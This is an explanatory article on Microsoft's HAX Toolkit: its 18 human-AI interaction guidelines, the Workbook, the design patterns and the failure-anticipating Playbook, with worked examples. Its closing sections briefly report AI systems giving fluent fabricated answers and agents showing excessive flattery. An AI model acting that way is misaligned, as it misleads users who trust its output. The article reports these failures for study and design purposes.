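# Microsoft's HAX Toolkit: the Workbook, Design Library and Playbook for human-AI interaction

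## The 18 guidelines and the team behind the toolkit

The Human-AI eXperience (HAX) Toolkit is a free set of planning and design tools for teams building products in which people use AI, such as voice assistants, route planners and shopping recommendations. It consists of 18 Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction, a planning spreadsheet (the HAX Workbook), a set of design patterns on a searchable website (the HAX Design Library), and a questionnaire that lists likely failures of a planned product (the HAX Playbook). Saleema Amershi of Microsoft Research and Mihaela Vorvoreanu of Aether, Microsoft's advisory body on AI ethics, led the project, according to Microsoft's *New toolkit aims to help teams create responsible human-AI experiences*. Microsoft released the toolkit in July 2021, and Vorvoreanu and Amershi's *Create human-centered AI with the Human-AI eXperience (HAX) Toolkit webinar* gives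 the launch date as July 19.

Aether stands for AI, Ethics, and Effects in Engineering and Research. Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher, and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded it in 2016, according to *Aether Committee*, a page on Horvitz's website. It advises senior leadership and runs working groups on particular topics, including human-AI interaction, while a separate Office of Responsible AI administers the company's binding rules. Microsoft's *The HAX Toolkit Project* (2021) lists twelve members and four interns on the toolkit's team. Three of the twelve (Amershi, Vorvoreanu and Adam Fourney) also worked on the 2019 paper that introduced the Guidelines, and the rest of the toolkit builds on that paper.

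### Why AI products strain ordinary interface rules

Long before AI features became common, designers had rules for good interfaces, such as preventing errors and keeping a product's look and behavior consistent, with few unexpected changes. Amershi, Weld and colleagues argue in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019) that products with AI features have trouble following either rule.

AI features make inferences under uncertainty, so they routinely produce false positives and false negatives. A camera or microphone feature may respond differently because of lighting or background noise that the user didn't notice. An autocomplete feature may suggest different words for the same text after an update to its language model, and a search engine that personalizes its results will give two people different answers to the same query. This inconsistency can confuse users, reduce their confidence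 and lead them to stop using the feature. Errors are also too common for designers to prevent them all, so much of the design work concerns what users can do after an error occurs.

Features that work in the background can also fail without the user noticing. For example, a filter might hide posts or emails that the user wanted to see.

Classic interaction guidelines still hold for AI systems, according to Vorvoreanu, Amershi and Collisson (2019) in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, an article for practitioners with the same title as the paper. But practitioners lacked guidance for the problems AI adds. Microsoft's *The HAX Toolkit story* quotes one who, after years in design, called AI "the most ambiguous space I've ever worked in". Advice existed, but it was scattered across conferences in several fields, often in the closing pages of papers on other topics.

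### The Guidelines

Amershi and colleagues sorted the Guidelines into four groups, according to when in a person's use of a product each is likely to matter.

| When | Guideline | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Initially | G1 Make clear what the system can do | Users can tell what the AI is for |
| | G2 Make clear how well the system can do what it can do | Users know roughly how often to expect mistakes |
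| During interaction | G3 Time services based on context | The product acts or interrupts at a suitable moment |
| | G4 Show contextually relevant information | What appears bears on the task at hand |
| | G5 Match relevant social norms | Tone and behavior suit the user's situation and culture |
| | G6 Mitigate social biases | Output does not reinforce unfair stereotypes |
| When wrong | G7 Support efficient invocation | Users can easily call up the AI when they need it |
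| | G8 Support efficient dismissal | Users can easily ignore or close unwanted help |
| | G9 Support efficient correction | Users can easily edit or undo a wrong result |
| | G10 Scope services when in doubt | When unsure, the product asks, offers options or does less |
| | G11 Make clear why the system did what it did | Users can get an explanation of a result |
| Over time | G12 Remember recent interactions | Users can refer back to what they just did |
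| | G13 Learn from user behavior | The product adapts to a person's habits |
| | G14 Update and adapt cautiously | Changes do not disrupt what the user is doing |
| | G15 Encourage granular feedback | Users can react to single results as they go |
| | G16 Convey the consequences of user actions | Users can see how an action will affect later behavior |
| | G17 Provide global controls | Settings govern what the AI monitors and how it behaves |
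| | G18 Notify users about changes | Users learn of new or altered capabilities |

The "when wrong" group covers both bad answers and features that fail to start when the user expects them, which is why it includes invocation (G7) as well as correction (G9).

Examples from the paper make the shorter titles easier to understand. A phone keyboard follows G10 when it cannot predict the next word with confidence, so it offers three or four suggestions and leaves the choice to the user. A navigation app broke the same guideline when it could not find a restaurant and failed to suggest others nearby. A shopping site broke G14 when a shopper who had been looking at tennis balls clicked on one camera and the site replaced all the tennis recommendations with electronics. A search engine did better by keeping its results in the same order when the user came back from a page.

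G15 and G17 look similar but differ in scale. G15 covers granular feedback, such as marking one email as important, while G17 covers global controls, such as a setting that lets a photo organizer use location history. An email product can offer granular feedback without global controls. One in the study came close to this, since the only setting for its importance filter was an on-off switch.

### How the team made them

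The team collected 168 candidate recommendations. Some came from guidelines inside and outside Microsoft, which the team checked against a sample of AI products and against customers' reviews and bug reports. Others came from public articles and scholarly papers. Three team members clustered the 168 into 35 concepts and discarded those that were too vague to design for ("build trust"), too tied to one kind of product ("establish that the bot is not human") or not specific to AI ("display output effectively"), which left 20 draft guidelines.

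Horvitz, the co-founder of Aether, was one of the paper's authors. In 1999 he had published principles for mixed-initiative systems, in which the user and an automated service can each take the lead. Amershi and colleagues note that eight of the final 18 Guidelines map to those principles. They left out one of his central ideas, that a system should choose its action by weighing the expected benefits and drawbacks of acting on an uncertain inference against those of waiting for the user. That decision happens inside the model, and the team wanted guidelines that an evaluator could check by looking at the interface.

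The team next adapted heuristic evaluation, a cheap usability test in which a few evaluators go through an interface and note where it breaks a list of rules. They used it to test the draft guidelines rather than the interfaces. Eleven members each spent an hour with AI products or features of their choice, 13 in all, looking for places that followed or broke each guideline and noting where the draft was unclear.

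The team changed the list a good deal after this trial. They merged "fallback to a human where appropriate" into G10 and an item about privacy permissions into G17. They dropped advice to be "especially conservative in the beginning" because nobody could find an example of it in an interface. They also required each guideline to start with a verb, run to about three to ten words and contain no conjunctions, so that an evaluator could judge one thing at a time. They therefore split a single item on invocation, correction and dismissal into G7, G8 and G9, and the list now had 18 guidelines.

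### What 49 practitioners found

For the main study, the team recruited 49 people with at least a year's experience of working in or studying human-computer interaction. Most were researchers and designers. Each examined one AI feature in a product they already knew. The study covered 20 products, two from each of ten categories, including email, navigation, web search, music and voice assistants. Two of the products were Microsoft's. For each guideline, participants first decided whether it applied to the feature. If it did, they gave examples and rated each on a five-point scale from "clearly violated" to "clearly applied".

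The team then cleaned the data. It removed 55 duplicates and 73 answers in which someone had ticked "does not apply" merely because no example came to mind, and it reclassified as violations 20 more in which the participant had in fact described one. After these and some smaller adjustments, 785 examples remained:

- 313 applications
- 277 violations
- 89 neutral ratings
- 106 cases of "does not apply"

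Participants found almost as many examples of popular 2018 products breaking the Guidelines as following them. These counts include only what participants noticed and reported in about an hour, so they are not compliance rates.

Participants often found G1, G4 and G12 in use. Products tended to show what they did, offer information that suited the moment and remember recent activity. G2, G11 and G17 were relevant but frequently violated. G11, on explanations, had one of the highest violation counts and one of the lowest counts of "does not apply", so participants could imagine an explanation being useful but usually could not get one. "I have no idea why this is being shown to me," one wrote about a shopping site. Other products gave poor explanations. A navigation app called its suggestion the "best route" without giving criteria. Amershi and colleagues add that a company may have reasons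 to withhold an explanation, since a search engine that explained its rankings would help web page authors game them.

Participants most often answered "does not apply" for three guidelines: G3 (timing), G5 (social norms) and G6 (social biases). G3 seemed irrelevant to people testing products that act only on request, which is reasonable because those products never interrupt the user. The answers on G5 and G6 are more troubling, because participants disagreed about the same products. One saw no possible bias in a navigation app "unless users are biased against fastest route". Another pointed out that users could not set a walking speed, so the app assumed that everyone was healthy. One participant found nothing in a voice assistant that could reinforce a bias, while another objected to its default female voice as a secretarial stereotype. Participants also rated these two guidelines the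 least clear. Amershi and colleagues conclude that a team may need diverse evaluators, or special training and tools, to apply them. If a team has neither, its "does not apply" answer for G6 is weak evidence that the product has no bias problem.

The team also counted 56 cases in the study where a participant mistook one guideline for another. Eight were between G1 (what the system can do) and G11 (why it did something), and seven were between G12 (short-term memory) and G13 (long-term learning). The team rewrote nine guidelines in response. In the final stage, 11 experts from the same company compared the old and new wording. For each guideline except G15, most preferred the new version. The team kept the new G15 because it was easier to tell apart from G17. Five of the 11 experts still found G1 and G2 hard to distinguish, although ten agreed that the two meant different things.

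### How far the study reaches

Microsoft describes the Guidelines as validated, but the study tested whether practitioners could understand each guideline and recognize it in real products, not whether products that follow the Guidelines serve their users better than products that don't. The study included no ordinary users, and the researchers recruited participants through internal mailing lists at one large software company. They thought the inclusion of 11 interns from outside universities reduced this limitation somewhat, and that the participants were unlikely to have gained all their training and experience inside the company.

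The guidelines turned up widely across product categories. Amershi and colleagues write that every guideline appeared in every category, but this contradicts their own report of no instance of G10 in the social networks and none of G14 in the activity trackers. These two are hard to observe in one sitting because an evaluator rarely knows when a system is in doubt (G10) and cannot watch it change over months (G14). Voice assistants drew the most "does not apply" answers. Amershi and colleagues expected that products without a graphical interface would need additional guidelines, as would high-risk uses such as semi-autonomous vehicles, robot-assisted surgery and finance.

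The Guidelines can also conflict with each other. A complex model may learn well from a person's behavior (G13), but its complexity can make it hard to tell the person what effect a given action will have (G16). Microsoft's *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design* therefore warns against using them as a simple checklist and presents them as a basis for discussion between designers and engineers. A good score doesn't settle the ethical questions either. Amershi and colleagues point out that a system can satisfy both G5 and G6 and still seriously damage someone's livelihood.

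### From guidelines to tools

Once product teams began to apply the Guidelines, Microsoft found that they needed more than a good list. The first difficulty was timing, because many of the Guidelines affect which data a team collects and how it trains its model. A designer who raises them after the model is finished may be asking for expensive changes. For example, a team can't tell users how often a system makes mistakes (G2) unless someone has measured them. Planning cost less when designers, engineers, data scientists and product managers did it together at the start, and the HAX Workbook gives them a structure for that conversation.

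Teams that did plan early struggled to choose among the several ways to apply each Guideline to their product. Microsoft responded with design patterns, drawn from hundreds of examples in everyday products, and put them in the HAX Design Library.

Teams also tended to discover problems in human-AI interaction late in development, when repairs usually cost more. Testing for them earlier is difficult because a team has to think of the failures before it has a working system. The HAX Playbook uses a description of the planned product to generate failure scenarios.

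## Planning and designing with the Workbook and the Design Library

A team applying the Guidelines has to decide which of the 18 matter for its product and what resources each would take, then turn each chosen Guideline into something a user sees or hears. On the toolkit's home page, Microsoft (2022) suggests learning the Guidelines first, planning with the Workbook, designing with the patterns, and using the Playbook while prototyping. Teams can also use individual tools as they need them.

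### Who uses the Workbook, and when

The Workbook is an Excel spreadsheet that comes with slides for introducing it to a team. Microsoft's *HAX Workbook* recommends using it when a team is defining the requirements of a new product or redesigning an existing one. User experience (UX) designers, AI developers, project managers and engineers should all take part.

The engineers need to be there because, as one team told Microsoft, many of the Guidelines depend on "the engineering more than the design". For example, a phone assistant can ask which of two people the user meant only if its model can return two candidates. If the team specifies a model that returns only the best match, a designer can't fix that later with a dialog box.

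*Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* (2022) collected 280 recommendations from Microsoft, Google, Apple and other industry sources, and reduced them to 249 by removing or combining similar ones. The recommendations stressed combining AI with UX design but did not describe how designers and engineers might collaborate. The Workbook, which Microsoft had released a year earlier, partly fills this gap by having all four groups answer the same questions about the same Guidelines.

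Over 40 practitioners from a range of jobs helped Microsoft develop the Workbook, and the company tested it with product teams. In its account, Microsoft does not say what those tests measured. The practitioners' involvement is not evidence that teams who use the Workbook build better products.

### The five steps

Microsoft lists five steps:

1. Choose the Guidelines that are relevant to the planned product or feature.
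2. Estimate what the high-impact Guidelines would require in the interface, AI, data and engineering. The design patterns can help here.
3. Outline the same four kinds of requirement for each Guideline, starting with the high-impact ones, and estimate the effort in T-shirt sizes.
4. Decide which Guidelines to implement, weighing the effect on users against the cost.
5. Track progress.

T-shirt sizing is a rough way to estimate work. A team labels each task from extra small (XS) to extra large (XL), rather than predicting hours, and agrees on what the labels mean. In abdussalam's *Product Design Effort Estimation Worksheet*, a small task takes half a week to a week, a medium one takes one to three weeks, and an extra large one takes five weeks or more. The labels suit early planning, when nobody knows enough about the product to estimate precisely.

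Steps 2 and 3 both have the team work out interface, AI, data and engineering requirements, and step 3 adds only the T-shirt sizes. No step has the team rate impact, although steps 2 and 3 refer to high-impact Guidelines and step 4 has the team weigh impact against cost. The most likely explanation is that step 2 was meant to be the impact rating and someone pasted in a description of step 3 by mistake. Microsoft's *Design patterns* gives this reading some support because it tells teams to consult the patterns at step 3, while the Workbook page mentions them at step 2. Microsoft edited the Workbook page in February 2026 but left the overlap in place, and the page still links to a spreadsheet and slides uploaded in May 2021. A team can avoid the problem by rating impact right after step 1 and treating steps 2 and 3 as one.

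A session should end with a ranked list of work items, covering which Guidelines to implement first and how. The list's quality depends on the team's judgment, because the team doesn't check its ratings against users or data in any of the five steps. Step 1 carries the most risk because the team doesn't reconsider dropped Guidelines in later steps. A team could, for example, wrongly drop G6 (social biases), on which participants in the 2019 study disagreed.

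### From product examples to design patterns

Once a team has chosen a Guideline, it must decide how to carry it out. Teams had asked Microsoft for a source that was "trusted and credible" and did not favor one point of view. Microsoft based the patterns on common solutions in its collection of product examples and on published research on human-AI interaction. It then checked with UX designers who work on AI that the patterns were usable and useful.

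Every pattern has the same parts: a problem, a solution, when to use the solution, how to apply it, its benefits to users, common pitfalls, and examples from real products. A pattern's number starts with the number of its Guideline, so 10A, 10B and 10C are all ways to carry out G10. The patterns are not specific to one kind of interface, so a team can use the same one in a voice assistant or a website.

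Microsoft reported in 2021 that the library launched with 33 patterns for eight of the 18 Guidelines. Visitors could filter the library by Guideline, by product category (such as email or navigation) and by application type (such as search or image recognition).

The filters narrow the examples more than the patterns, because Microsoft tags the patterns very broadly. Its entry for G10, *Scope services when in doubt* (2021), is tagged with 12 product categories and 13 application types. When filtered to social networks, the *HAX Design Library* still shows all three G10 patterns, but with no social network examples. It shows the G11 patterns with examples from Pinterest, Instagram and Goodreads.

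Examples are short. The one for Microsoft News is a screenshot from July 2020 and a sentence from Microsoft explaining that the service asks first-time users to select their interests. Such an entry shows that a company once shipped the design, but not whether users liked it or whether the product still works that way.

### Three ways to handle doubt

The three patterns for G10 (scope services when in doubt) suit different kinds of doubt.

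**10A: Disambiguate before acting.** The product asks the user to clarify before it acts. Microsoft's *Pattern 10A* requires a system that can compute its own uncertainty and list the likely interpretations. The designer and an AI specialist choose the level of uncertainty at which the product should ask. When confidence is high, it may be better not to interrupt, and when it is extremely low, the team should consider suppressing the feature. A small, fixed set of options should stay in a consistent order, while options drawn from a large, open set should be listed with the most likely first. Pitfalls include options that are irrelevant or too similar, and endless rounds of questions.

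**10B: Avoid cold starts by eliciting user preferences.** A cold start occurs when a system knows nothing about a new user and so cannot personalize anything. To avoid this, the product might ask the user to pick favorite films or cuisines. Microsoft reserves this approach for cases where other methods have failed, because the questions burden users and distract them from what they came to do. It advises teams to collect as little information as possible, let users stop partway, and consider making all the questions optional.

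**10C: Fall back to other strategies.** If the system is too uncertain to act, the product switches to a simpler model, an older technology or a person. Microsoft's *Fall back to other strategies* mentions safety-critical products, products that must respond very quickly, and contracts that require a service to stay available. Users may not notice a switch between two similar automated methods. A handoff to a person needs more care, because it can fail if the signal comes too late or leaves users unsure how to take over.

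Pattern 10A requires a usable measure of uncertainty, 10B takes some of the user's time and personal data, and 10C requires a second system or an available person. A team that wrote only "follow G10" in its specification would still have to choose among them.

### Seven ways to explain a result

G11 covers explanations and has seven patterns. The table applies each to an imaginary film recommender.

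| Pattern | What a film recommender might do |
|---|---|
| 11A Local explanations | Put a note under one film to explain why it appears |
| 11B Global explanations | Describe on a help page how the service chooses films in general |
| 11C Present properties of system outputs | Label a film "short comedy, popular this week" |
| 11D Map system input attributes to system outputs | Say "You asked for family films under two hours" |
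| 11E Map user behaviors to system outputs | Say "You watched three heist films this month" |
| 11F Example-based explanations | Show other films that the system treats as similar |
| 11G "What if?" explanations | Let users change a preference and watch the list change |

The first two patterns concern how much an explanation covers, and most of the others are styles of explanation, so a team will often combine the two kinds. For example, the note under a film (11A) could mention what the user has watched (11E).

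The conditions for choosing between 11A and 11B are less helpful than they should be. Microsoft's *Pattern 11B* recommends a global explanation when the user wants to understand the system's reasoning "about a specific action", which better describes when to use a local one. The problem statement on the same page is clearer. It presents 11B as a pattern for when the user needs to understand how the system works in general.

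Explanations can also do harm. Microsoft's *Guideline 11* warns that the mere presence of an explanation has been shown to increase trust, so people may rely on a system even when it could be wrong. Microsoft's *Local explanations* therefore advises against explaining decisions in which the system has low confidence. Instead, it directs teams to G2's patterns for communicating uncertainty and to G10.

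When a model does not provide explanations for the interface to show, Microsoft suggests that designers press their team to adopt known methods for generating them.

### Worked example: which Bill?

Microsoft illustrates G10 with an assistant that makes phone calls and cannot determine whom to call. It can ask, "Do you mean Bill G. or Bill C.?" This question can inconvenience the user less than a call to the wrong person. The following example applies the Workbook and the library to that assistant. All ratings, sizes and probabilities are illustrative.

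At step 1, the team selects G10 because many people have contacts who share a first name, and speech recognition adds uncertainty. It also selects G11 because users may wonder why the assistant chose a particular Bill. It leaves out G3 (timing) because the assistant acts only on request. The team then rates the two Guidelines, outlines how to apply them and estimates the work involved.

| | G10: Scope services when in doubt | G11: Make clear why the system did what it did |
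|---|---|---|
| Impact on users | High: a wrong call disturbs someone and may embarrass the caller | Low: the explanation comes after the call has started |
| Interface | A short question, spoken and on screen, with names to choose from | A line of text in the call history |
| Model | A probability for each contact | A record of what decided the match |
| Data | Past requests, each paired with the contact the user meant | The user's past calls |
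| Engineering | Hold the call until the user answers, and handle silence or cancellation | Pass the reason from the model to the screen |
| Size | M | S |
| Rank | 1 | 2 |

G11 takes less work to implement, but the team ranks G10 first because it prevents the wrong call, while G11 only explains it afterward. The advice against explaining low-confidence decisions also supports this ranking.

The sizes depend on facts that a designer may not know. Suppose the data scientist says that the current model returns one name and no probabilities. Implementing G10 would then require a new model, and its size would change from M to XL. The team might still do it first, or it might ship a safeguard that is easier to build, such as a two-second delay in which the user can cancel. That delay would apply G8 (dismissal), so the team would have to go back and rate G8 too.

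If the probabilities are available, the team can look up the G10 patterns. 10A fits best because the system can measure its uncertainty and name the likely candidates. 10B would have every user mark their favorite contacts during setup, which is a lot of work to prevent an occasional mix-up. 10C is useful as a backup.

The team now has to decide when the assistant should ask. Let *p* be the probability that the likeliest contact is the right one, *W* the cost to the user of a wrong call, and *Q* the cost of answering a question. If the assistant calls at once, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *W*. If it asks, and the answer settles the matter, the cost is *Q*. Asking is therefore better when:

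*p* < 1 − *Q*/*W*

If a wrong call is ten times as bad as an unnecessary question, the threshold is 0.9. The assistant therefore asks when Bill G. is at 0.55 and Bill C. is at 0.40, but calls Bill G. when he is at 0.96. Horvitz proposed this kind of weighing in 1999, and the Guidelines leave it out. Pattern 10A does not give a formula, but a team that uses it still has to set the threshold.

Contacts form a large, open set, so the assistant names the most likely Bill first. If the user answers "neither", it should not keep guessing. Microsoft suggests 10B when disambiguation fails, but questions about preferences would be odd when the user is trying to make a call. It makes more sense to hand control to the user (10C) by showing the contact list.

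The completed Workbook would record that G10 has high impact, medium cost and first priority, but not whether the model is right nine times out of ten when it assigns a probability of 0.9. If the model is overconfident, the assistant will call the wrong Bill without asking, even if the team filled in the spreadsheet carefully. The team could find this problem only by testing with real requests.

### What Microsoft has added for generative AI

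The library has grown since 2021, mainly through new examples, many of them from Copilot, the AI assistant that Microsoft began adding to its Office programs in 2023. The *HAX Design Library* uses Copilot in Word to illustrate 10A, and Copilot in Word, Outlook and PowerPoint to illustrate 9B, which lets users make detailed edits to a result. It also uses Copilot in Outlook to illustrate 2D, on alerts about low performance. Its productivity listings include Copilot in Excel under local explanations.

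Other companies' products also appear, including the writing tools Jasper and Grammarly, and AlphaCode, Google DeepMind's system for writing computer programs. The application types now include generative AI and large language models, so a team building a chatbot can look for examples closer to its own product. The G10 entry also has a tag for reliability, a design goal.

Some of the new examples fit their patterns only loosely. Microsoft's *Github Copilot*, an entry with a screenshot from March 2022, places the coding assistant under 10A because it generates several solutions and lets the programmer choose. The phone assistant asks before it acts, and only when in doubt, whereas GitHub Copilot generates its solutions before the programmer chooses. The entry also doesn't mention a measure of uncertainty. Offering several drafts may still be a good design, but a team that copies it may not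 meet the conditions for 10A.

A few additions come from research. Microsoft's *Verification-focused explanations* cites a 2023 paper by Fok and Weld and describes explanations that give users evidence to check an AI's answer. This is a useful addition to G11, given the warning that explanations can make people trust a system too much. Under G2, the library lists "AI-framed questioning", which is also a technique rather than a product.

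The patterns have changed less. In August 2026 Microsoft still said they were available for eight Guidelines, the same number as at launch, and gave no total. The pattern letters in the library and its cross-references show at least 28 patterns across six Guidelines: five for G1, four for G2, five for G9, three for G10, seven for G11 and four for G16. The total could still be the original 33, or Microsoft may have added a few.

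The Design Library has examples but no patterns for some Guidelines, including G5 (social norms), one of the two that practitioners found least clear in 2019. The library's productivity listings illustrate G5 with Copilot in PowerPoint, Microsoft Word and Google Photos. A team can see what those products did, but it has no list of conditions or pitfalls to help it decide whether to do the same.

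## Anticipating failures with the Playbook

A team must anticipate wrong calls before it can use the Workbook or the design patterns to prevent them. Microsoft built the HAX Playbook to help teams do this.

### Why teams tested only the ideal case

In *Planning for Natural Language Failures with the AI Playbook*, Hong, Fourney and colleagues (2021) interviewed 12 practitioners at a large technology company who all worked on natural language products, which take in or produce ordinary speech or text. Their teams often built no prototype, or built one that covered only idealized scenarios, because they lacked suitable tools and had little time. Such a team may design a screen for requests the system interprets correctly but none for requests it misinterprets, so users discover the gap after launch.

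The interviews shaped the design of the tool, which the paper calls the AI Playbook. Hong and colleagues then evaluated it and saw potential for it to encourage teams to prioritize failure scenarios alongside ideal ones, and to standardize how they describe AI failures from the user's point of view. They also saw potential for it to act as a "boundary object", something that people in different professions can each use in their own way. For example, an engineer might read "transcription error" as a problem with the speech model, while a designer reads it as a page of wrong results. These benefits concern how teams plan and communicate, and don't show that products designed with the Playbook fail less often.

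### Four types of failure

Hong and colleagues sorted language failures into four types: attention, perception, understanding and response. *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues, 2023) traces these types to Herbert Clark's model of how people reach mutual understanding in conversation. Paek and Horvitz had applied Clark's four levels to machines. Hong and colleagues renamed the levels after conducting interviews, and concentrated on failures that are either very common or rare but very serious.

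The examples below come from 199 failures that Baughan and colleagues collected from 107 users of voice assistants.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | The system doesn't start when it should, or starts when it shouldn't | A user asked a coworker to share a screen, and the assistant offered to help |
| Perception | The system captures the input wrongly | A user asked for the temperature in Murrieta, California, and got Marietta, Georgia |
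| Understanding | The system captures the words but not the meaning | A user asked the age of a fighter named Johnny Walker and got the founding date of the whiskey company |
| Response | The system understands the request but gives a wrong answer or none | An assistant said a restaurant was open until 1 am, but it had closed at 11:30 pm |

The order of the failure types matters when a team looks for a cause. The system gave the wrong answer about Marietta because it misheard the name, so a better source of weather data would not have helped. Baughan and colleagues therefore checked each failure against the types in order and stopped at the first that fit.

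Users surveyed about trust were fairly forgiving when an assistant was activated by mistake, because this did not stop them from doing anything. Their trust fell more when the assistant kept listening after they had finished speaking, although this accounted for only seven of the 199 reports. A team that ranked failures by number of complaints could therefore put a damaging one near the bottom.

### From questions to a list of tests

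Microsoft's *HAX Playbook* (2021), the web page that introduces the tool, describes a short process. The published code fills in the details:

1. Someone on the team answers multiple-choice questions about the planned system, one per page. An answer can bring up a further question.
2. Each answer can also bring up help cards, which explain what that choice means for the design. The color of a card's border shows how important it is.
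3. At the end, the Playbook combines the answers into a list of success and failure scenarios, grouped by category.
4. The team shares the list or exports it to its project management software, where each failure becomes an item to design for or test before release.

The Playbook assembles its scenarios from prewritten text rather than generating them with a language model. The user's answers determine which parts appear, so the same answers always produce the same list, which makes it easy for colleagues to check. But the list can't include a failure that the prewritten text doesn't cover.

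### Writing a Playbook for another kind of AI

Microsoft publishes the code on GitHub so that others can extend the Playbook beyond language products. Two data files hold the survey and its content. `survey.json` contains the questions, the possible answers and the rules for when each question appears. `content.json` contains the introduction, instructions, help cards, tasks and closing message. A specialist in medical imaging, for example, could write a Playbook for that field by replacing the two files, without changing the program that displays them.

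The author first builds the questions in a visual editor and copies the result into the survey file. A script then creates a matching content file with empty spaces for the text. The author can also set conditions for individual tasks. A task about background noise might carry this rule, so that it appears only for products that take spoken input:

`"visibleIf": "{input} = 'speech'"`

The survey uses only single-choice lists, dropdown menus and yes-or-no questions. This keeps the tool simple, but a team can't describe a feature that its questions and answer options don't cover.

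### Simulating failures without a model

The Playbook includes guidance on cheaply simulating a system's behavior for early user tests. A common method is the Wizard of Oz study, in which participants think they are using a working system while a hidden designer produces its responses. The team needs only a rough interface and a person to stand in for the model.

Designers seldom include errors in these studies. *Wizard of Errors* (Jansen and Colombo, 2022) cites a finding that only 3.7% of Wizard of Oz studies of human-robot interaction contained deliberate errors. Waiting for errors to occur naturally is slow, even with a real model. If a system gets one search in twenty wrong, a participant who makes ten searches has about a 60% chance of seeing no errors (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), in which case the team would learn nothing about recovery from that session.

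Jansen and Colombo built a web tool that lets designers add errors on purpose. Before the study, the designer fills in a table with four wrong results for each correct one. If the correct result is sugar, a "similarity error" might be salt and a "wild error" might be a carrot. A "segmentation error" comes from attending to the wrong part of the input, and a "no-recognition error" gives no result. During the session, the designer chooses which result to send while the tool shows the accuracy so far.

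Ten design students tried the tool by playing an image recognition system for a smart kitchen counter. Their accuracy was fairly close to the targets, averaging 59% when the target was 50% and 69% when it was 70%. But their errors did not resemble a model's. They mostly chose mistakes a person might make and hardly ever chose wild errors. They got coconut oil wrong 85% of the time, compared with 32% for the other ingredients, and one student explained that they had never used it. They also gave correct answers higher confidence scores, whereas a real model can be just as confident when it is wrong.

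This was a small group of students, but a team can easily avoid the problem they had by writing the errors before the session and drawing them at random, so that the designer doesn't choose only reasonable-looking mistakes.

### Worked example: spoken search

Microsoft gives the example of a voice search feature, where transcription errors and background noise are among the most common problems. As an illustration, suppose a hardware store wants to add such a feature to its app.

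| | Transcription error | Background noise |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | A customer asks for "fifteen-watt bulbs" and the system writes "fifty-watt bulbs" | Someone is using a saw nearby, so the system can't tell that the customer has finished |
| What the customer sees | An ordinary page of bulbs, all with the wrong wattage | A listening icon that keeps spinning, then "Sorry, I didn't catch that" |
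| A way to recover | The transcript appears above the results, where the customer can edit it or tap "fifteen" instead | A button ends the recording, and a keyboard opens with any words already captured |
| How to simulate it | A designer who is listening types the wrong number | A designer waits eight seconds, then sends the error message |

The noise problem is annoying but obvious, while the transcription error is easier to miss and may lead a customer to buy the wrong bulbs. The recovery design works only if customers look at the transcript, so the team should first test whether they do.

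The team could ask five customers to make eight searches each, with one prepared error of each kind at a random point. It would record whether customers notice the wrong number before choosing a product, and how many taps they need to correct it. If one customer in three would miss the error, the chance that at least one of the five misses it is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87%. A test this small is therefore likely to expose a serious design problem, but the team can't use it to estimate how often the finished system will mishear people.

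*Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a newer classification of dictation errors, suggests some additions to the list, including text in the wrong writing system, two-language messages that lose one of the languages, and audio that the app never sends to the speech system. A store with bilingual customers would need to test two-language messages. The paper also cautions that a missing word doesn't prove that the speech model failed, because the service may have lost it while detecting where speech began or ended. A list of the failures users see helps designers prepare, but engineers still have to find the causes.

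### The case for testing the actual model

Moore, Liao and Subramonyam (2023), in *fAIlureNotes*, object that neither the Playbook nor Wizard of Errors lets designers work with a specific AI model, so designers have difficulty understanding how a model really behaves. The hardware store might learn from the Playbook that transcription errors are likely, but not that its chosen speech model confuses "fifteen" and "fifty" in one request out of ten, or does so mainly for customers with a particular accent.

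The tool that Moore and colleagues built for image recognition works on a real model. A designer picks a user scenario, marks what the model should recognize in a picture, runs the model and compares its output with those marks. The tool sorts the differences into types of failure and can generate more test images. UX practitioners were better at judging a model's fit to a particular use with this tool than with interactive model cards, which combine a model's documentation with a way to try it. The study did not compare the tool with the Playbook, so it does not show which one helps teams find more failures.

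Microsoft intends the Playbook for use before a team has a fully working system, and argues that some types of failure are foreseeable because AI models simplify the world. Moore and colleagues' interviews with ten practitioners support the need for early planning. Several practitioners released a first version quickly and relied on complaints and error logs to improve it, which can harm users and lead to costly changes.

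The case for using the Playbook before there is a system to test was stronger in 2021 than it is now. A team building a chatbot today can usually start with an existing language model and test it on the first day of the project. It has little reason to rely on the Playbook's general categories alone, although it can use them to decide what to test. The hardware store could take "background noise" from the Playbook, record a hundred requests in noisy workshops and run them through several speech models before choosing one.

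Some recent evidence also suggests that prepared lists help people think of failures. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied 73 experienced users of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. When asked to recall a time an agent had let them down, only 36 described a specific failure of the kind under study, and their answers covered 14 of the researchers' 23 categories. The researchers then showed each person written scenarios for five categories, and for each of the 23, at least one participant had experienced such a failure. Excessive flattery or apology was familiar to 13 of the 16 people who rated it, yet nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Remembering a past failure is different from predicting a new one, but a team that only asks itself "what could go wrong?" may well overlook failures in a similar way.

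### A fluent false answer

Microsoft last edited the Playbook's page in May 2023. In mid-2026 the page still described the tool as in preview for language scenarios "like conversational agents and text prediction". Conversational agents are products that talk with users, such as chatbots. The four failure types predate today's language models and AI agents, and fit some newer problems better than others.

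Suppose a chatbot supports its answer with a well-written summary of a study that doesn't exist. This is a response failure, since the system received and understood the question but answered it wrongly. That label describes the error but not the user's main difficulty, which is having no obvious reason to start correcting it. Likewise, the user who asked about the restaurant's closing time learned that the answer was wrong only after driving there.

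In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) analyzed 100,000 conversations with AI systems. In 79% of the failures they found, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Some of these users may have noticed and said nothing, so the figure doesn't measure how many were deceived. When the researchers replaced the original 2024-era responses with ones from three newer models, failures became much less common, but the vast majority of those that remained were still invisible in this sense.

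A useful scenario for this failure would therefore include what the user does next, such as copying the false study into a report. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which the consulting firm Deloitte delivered an A$440,000 report containing fabricated research and quotes, which people caught only after publication. To simulate this failure, a designer can put one false answer among several true ones and watch whether participants check the source.

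### A wrong action by an agent

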